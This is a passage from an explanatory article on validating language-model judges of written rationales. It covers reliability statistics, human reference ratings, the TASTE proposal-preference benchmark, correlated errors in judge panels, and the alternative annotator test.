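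The near-match on KR-20 is partly a coincidence. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about .470, but Haiku's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised it again. The remedy also requires correct verdicts for at least some of the texts, and anyone who has those can count the judge's mistakes directly. The main use of the remedy is to stop readers from taking .52 as a measure of the judge.

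Zhu raises the same concern about *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats a reliability below .70 as a sign that a model lacks the ability to judge. That study's reliability figures for understandability may be low partly because the chatbot conversations hardly differed in how understandable they were.

### People as the reference

For qualities such as clarity, people's ratings are usually the only reference available, but two groups of people following the same procedure can give contradictory results. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) took three published evaluations, each of which two other teams had repeated. For each evaluation, one repeat agreed with the original and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz then gave the same rating tasks to groups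 of language models, 12 groups in all. The models' results agreed with the original and the repeat that matched it.

One of the three evaluations used texts similar to rationales. People had ranked explanations of fact-checkers' verdicts on political claims by how well they covered the important points. The models' results correlated at .84 to .99 with the original results and at −.66 to .01 with the contradictory repeat. However, each correlation compares the average ranks of only three kinds of explanation, and with so few, unrelated scores would reach .84 or higher about 18% of the time.

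The second evaluation, of meeting summaries, mostly shows that the models could tell human summaries from machine ones, although having seven sets of summaries makes it seem stronger than the first. Nine groups of models had correlations of .89 to .97 with the original ratings. But people wrote one of the seven sets, which scored far above the rest, and one extreme point can produce a high correlation almost alone. When that set is left out of the published averages, the models' correlations with the original ratings fall to between .21 and .57, while the correlation between the original and the matching human repeat falls only from .99 to .88. The nine groups were also different combinations of the same six models, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems.

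The comparison is still useful for detecting mistakes. In the contradictory repeat, the human summaries averaged 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.70 in the original, and the scores had almost no correlation with any other set of results. Huidrom and Belz suspect a data-processing error. In the third evaluation, of basketball reports, the contradictory repeat often reversed the order in the other results, and they suggest someone may have accidentally flipped the signs of the scores. Agreement among models is much weaker evidence when two groups of people disagree because of different, defensible standards.

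*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer judges on a harder task, predicting which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A proposal is somewhat like a rationale because it argues that a study is worth doing, but judging one also requires forecasting which research will succeed. The benchmark appeared in August 2026 and has 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

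The 77% figure depends heavily on how the team chose the pairs. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each group of three proposals. The four split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

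| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart, proposals for the same question | 83% |
| The same, proposals for different questions | 79% |

Before any selection, experienced researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict. The final benchmark contains only clear preferences, and the human figure comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models did not do.

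For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two, which gave an estimated human agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. On either figure, 100% is not a realistic target for a judge. If the labels and the other researchers' scores were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would imply that each picked the better proposal about 87% of the time. A judge that always picked the better proposal would then match the labels only about 87% of the time. Noise in the labels limits a correlation in the same way.

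Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the rubric asked raters not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so by subtraction it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. When Fable 5 scored one proposal at a time from 1 to 5, as a rubric judge would, its accuracy was 58%, almost as high as in direct comparisons.

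Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model that does well on other tests may still be poor at judging the quality of an argument. The benchmark measures only how well models match researchers' preferences, not which proposals would lead to better research.

### What known answers can check

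Some parts of a rationale can be right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. Artificial answers like Zhu's can test a judge on these parts. Each of Zhu's answers contained a random selection of the ten points. A sentence on the same subject but with different content often replaced a missing point, so that a judge could not rely on topic or length alone.

One answer explains how a refrigerator works and contains five of the ten points. Haiku correctly gave no credit for the point that heat makes the refrigerant evaporate, because the answer had the heat flowing the wrong way. But it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentions.

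Across all the usable answers, Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing. Its totals had a correlation of .921 with the correct ones but were 0.46 points too high on average. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Those five are the obvious ones to rewrite, and an overall agreement figure would not have shown which lines they were.

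The shop could do the same with proof of purchase by deleting that condition from rationales that state it, then counting how often the judge still gives credit for it. With about 100 deletions, the shop could estimate an error rate near 10% to within 6 percentage points.

Such tests are usually easier than real grading. Zhu's answers to each question repeated the same sentences word for word, so the judge mostly had to detect whether a sentence was present. Zhu expects a realistic rubric to produce more errors. The error rates also exclude 30 of the 210 answers because the judge's output for them was unusable. At a pass mark of five points, treating those outputs as failing grades would lower the share of correct decisions from .928 to .852.

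Researchers can use known answers of this kind to check whether a rationale states the right rule, gets its arithmetic right, or describes the customer's message accurately. They can check much less with an answer key for the final decision, because a model can reach a correct decision through bad reasoning or a wrong one through mostly good reasoning. Faithfulness has something like a known answer only when a researcher has changed the input and seen the decision change. No answer key can settle whether a rationale is clear enough, and its usefulness depends on what readers do with it.

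### Why a panel has fewer votes than members

When neither people nor known answers are available, another judge is the cheapest reference, and several judges seem better still. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them is right 94% of the time. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* members is only as precise as the average of

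$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five members with a correlation of .70 are worth 1.3 independent members, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / .70, or 1.4.

Yang, Hou and Yang measured this correlation in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026). They tested juries of judges mainly on pairs of answers where one was known to be better or where people had compared the two. Some juries consisted of several runs of a single judge. On LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the errors of different runs of the same judge correlated at .944 to .972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and .664 to .706 for MiniMax's models.

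To predict how often a majority would be right, Yang and colleagues gave each question its own probability *q* that a run answers it correctly. A high correlation means that *q* is close to 1 for most questions and close to 0 for the rest, so extra runs mostly repeat the first one. Technically, *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters

$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)$$

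where *p* is the accuracy of a single run. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the model gives these results.

| Votes | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, correlation of .70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for correlation between votes. On a second set of comparisons, the errors were 9.3 and 0.4 points. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Repetition changed little in this example, but it is a poor test of voting because a judge that is wrong more often than right would get worse with independent votes.

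Repeated runs share errors because they come from the same judge, but panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families does not make errors independent when every judge gets the same prompt. A misleading pair may mislead all the judges, and judges trained on similar text may favor the same features of an answer. Their study included no rationales, and errors could be less correlated in a panel of stronger or more varied judges.

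This is consistent with the essay audit, in which one run from each of five judges ranked essays far more reliably than five runs from one judge. A mixed panel averages out errors that differ between its members but keeps shared errors, such as a preference for length. Unanimous verdicts from five judges should add little confidence unless someone has compared the judges' mistakes on texts with known answers.

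A panel can also repeat a mistake that the evaluator could have prevented. The newest MiniMax model in the study, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. If every vote presents the answers in the same order, this bias affects all the votes.

### A stricter standard for replacing people

A team that reports a correlation of .6 between its judge and its experts still has to decide whether .6 is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes/no test of whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts.

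Suppose a shop has three clerks and a judge score 100 rationales. It first sets one clerk aside. For each rationale, it calculates how far the judge's score and that clerk's score each are from the other two clerks' scores, using the root-mean-square difference for numerical scores. Because this measure uses the scores themselves, a judge that scores everything 1.5 points too high would lose most of these comparisons, even with a correlation of 1.

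Say the judge is closer on 20 rationales, the clerk is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good 85% of the time and the clerk 80% of the time. The test also gives the judge an allowance, ε, because a judge costs less than a person. If the shop sets ε at 0.10, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(0.80 - 0.85) - 0.10}{0.59/\sqrt{100}} \approx -2.5$$

where 0.59 is the standard deviation of the result across rationales, counting a win for the clerk as 1, a win for the judge as −1 and a tie as 0. A value this far below zero would occur less than 1% of the time if the judge were worse than the clerk by the full allowance. The judge therefore beats this clerk. The shop repeats the procedure with each of the other clerks absent and corrects for having run three tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the clerks.

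The outcome here depends on the allowance. Without it, *t* would be about −0.8, which could easily be due to chance. With enough rationales, a judge can pass despite being slightly worse than the clerks, so a report should always give the value of ε and the reason for choosing it.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one judge passed on nine of them. Some of those passes may be due to chance, because the correction for multiple comparisons covers the annotators within each test but not the number of judges tried. The best models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old. Giving the judges examples generally helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several of their answers did not bring similar gains.

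They also recommend comparing judges by the share of texts on which the judge is at least as good as the person left out, averaged over all the people. In the example with one clerk, the judge gets 85% and the clerk gets 80%. Both figures are high because most of the comparisons were ties.

The test is stricter than a correlation, but it becomes easier to pass as the people's scoring gets worse. If the clerks scored at random, none of them would represent the others well, and a judge that also scored at random could pass with enough rationales and a generous allowance. In results from Yang and colleagues, the human standard varied widely between datasets. The best judge's kappa was .753 on one, compared with .920 for people, and .620 on another, compared with .562. The judge exceeded the human figure on the second dataset mainly because that figure was low. Calderon and colleagues offer versions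 of the test that give better annotators more weight, use a single expert, or protect minority opinions. A team using any version should also publish how well the people agreed with one another.

The Visa study could not have used the test, despite its 26 experts, because it had only five texts.

### Matching the question to the figure

Zhu's table pairs questions about a judge and its checklist with the statistics that answer them. The table below does the same for rationales and adds the questions that only experiments can answer.

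| Question | Figure that answers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge rank rationales as experts do? | Rank correlation, with the reliability of the experts' scores | Expert scores for many rationales that differ in quality |
| Does the judge score too high or too low? | Average gap from the experts' scores | Expert scores on the same rubric |
| Does the judge pass and fail the right rationales? | Counts of correct and incorrect passes and failures | Reference verdicts that include enough failures |
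| Does the judge notice a false statement or a missing condition? | Rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected points, for each criterion | Rationales with known contents |
| Would the same judge give the same score again? | Standard deviation between runs, or the share of verdicts that stay the same | Separate runs of one configuration |
| Would another judge or prompt give the same result? | Generalizability coefficient for rankings, dependability coefficient for absolute scores | Several judges and prompts on the same rationales |
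| How much does a panel add to one judge? | Correlation between the judges' errors | Each judge's verdicts on rationales with reference verdicts |
| Can the judge take a person's place? | Result of the alternative annotator test, with the allowance and the people's agreement | At least three people and 50 to 100 rationales |
| Does the rationale report what produced the answer? | Share of influential inputs that rationales acknowledge | Changes to the input that are shown to change the answer |
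| Does the rationale help its readers? | Difference in correct decisions with and without it | An experiment with the intended readers |
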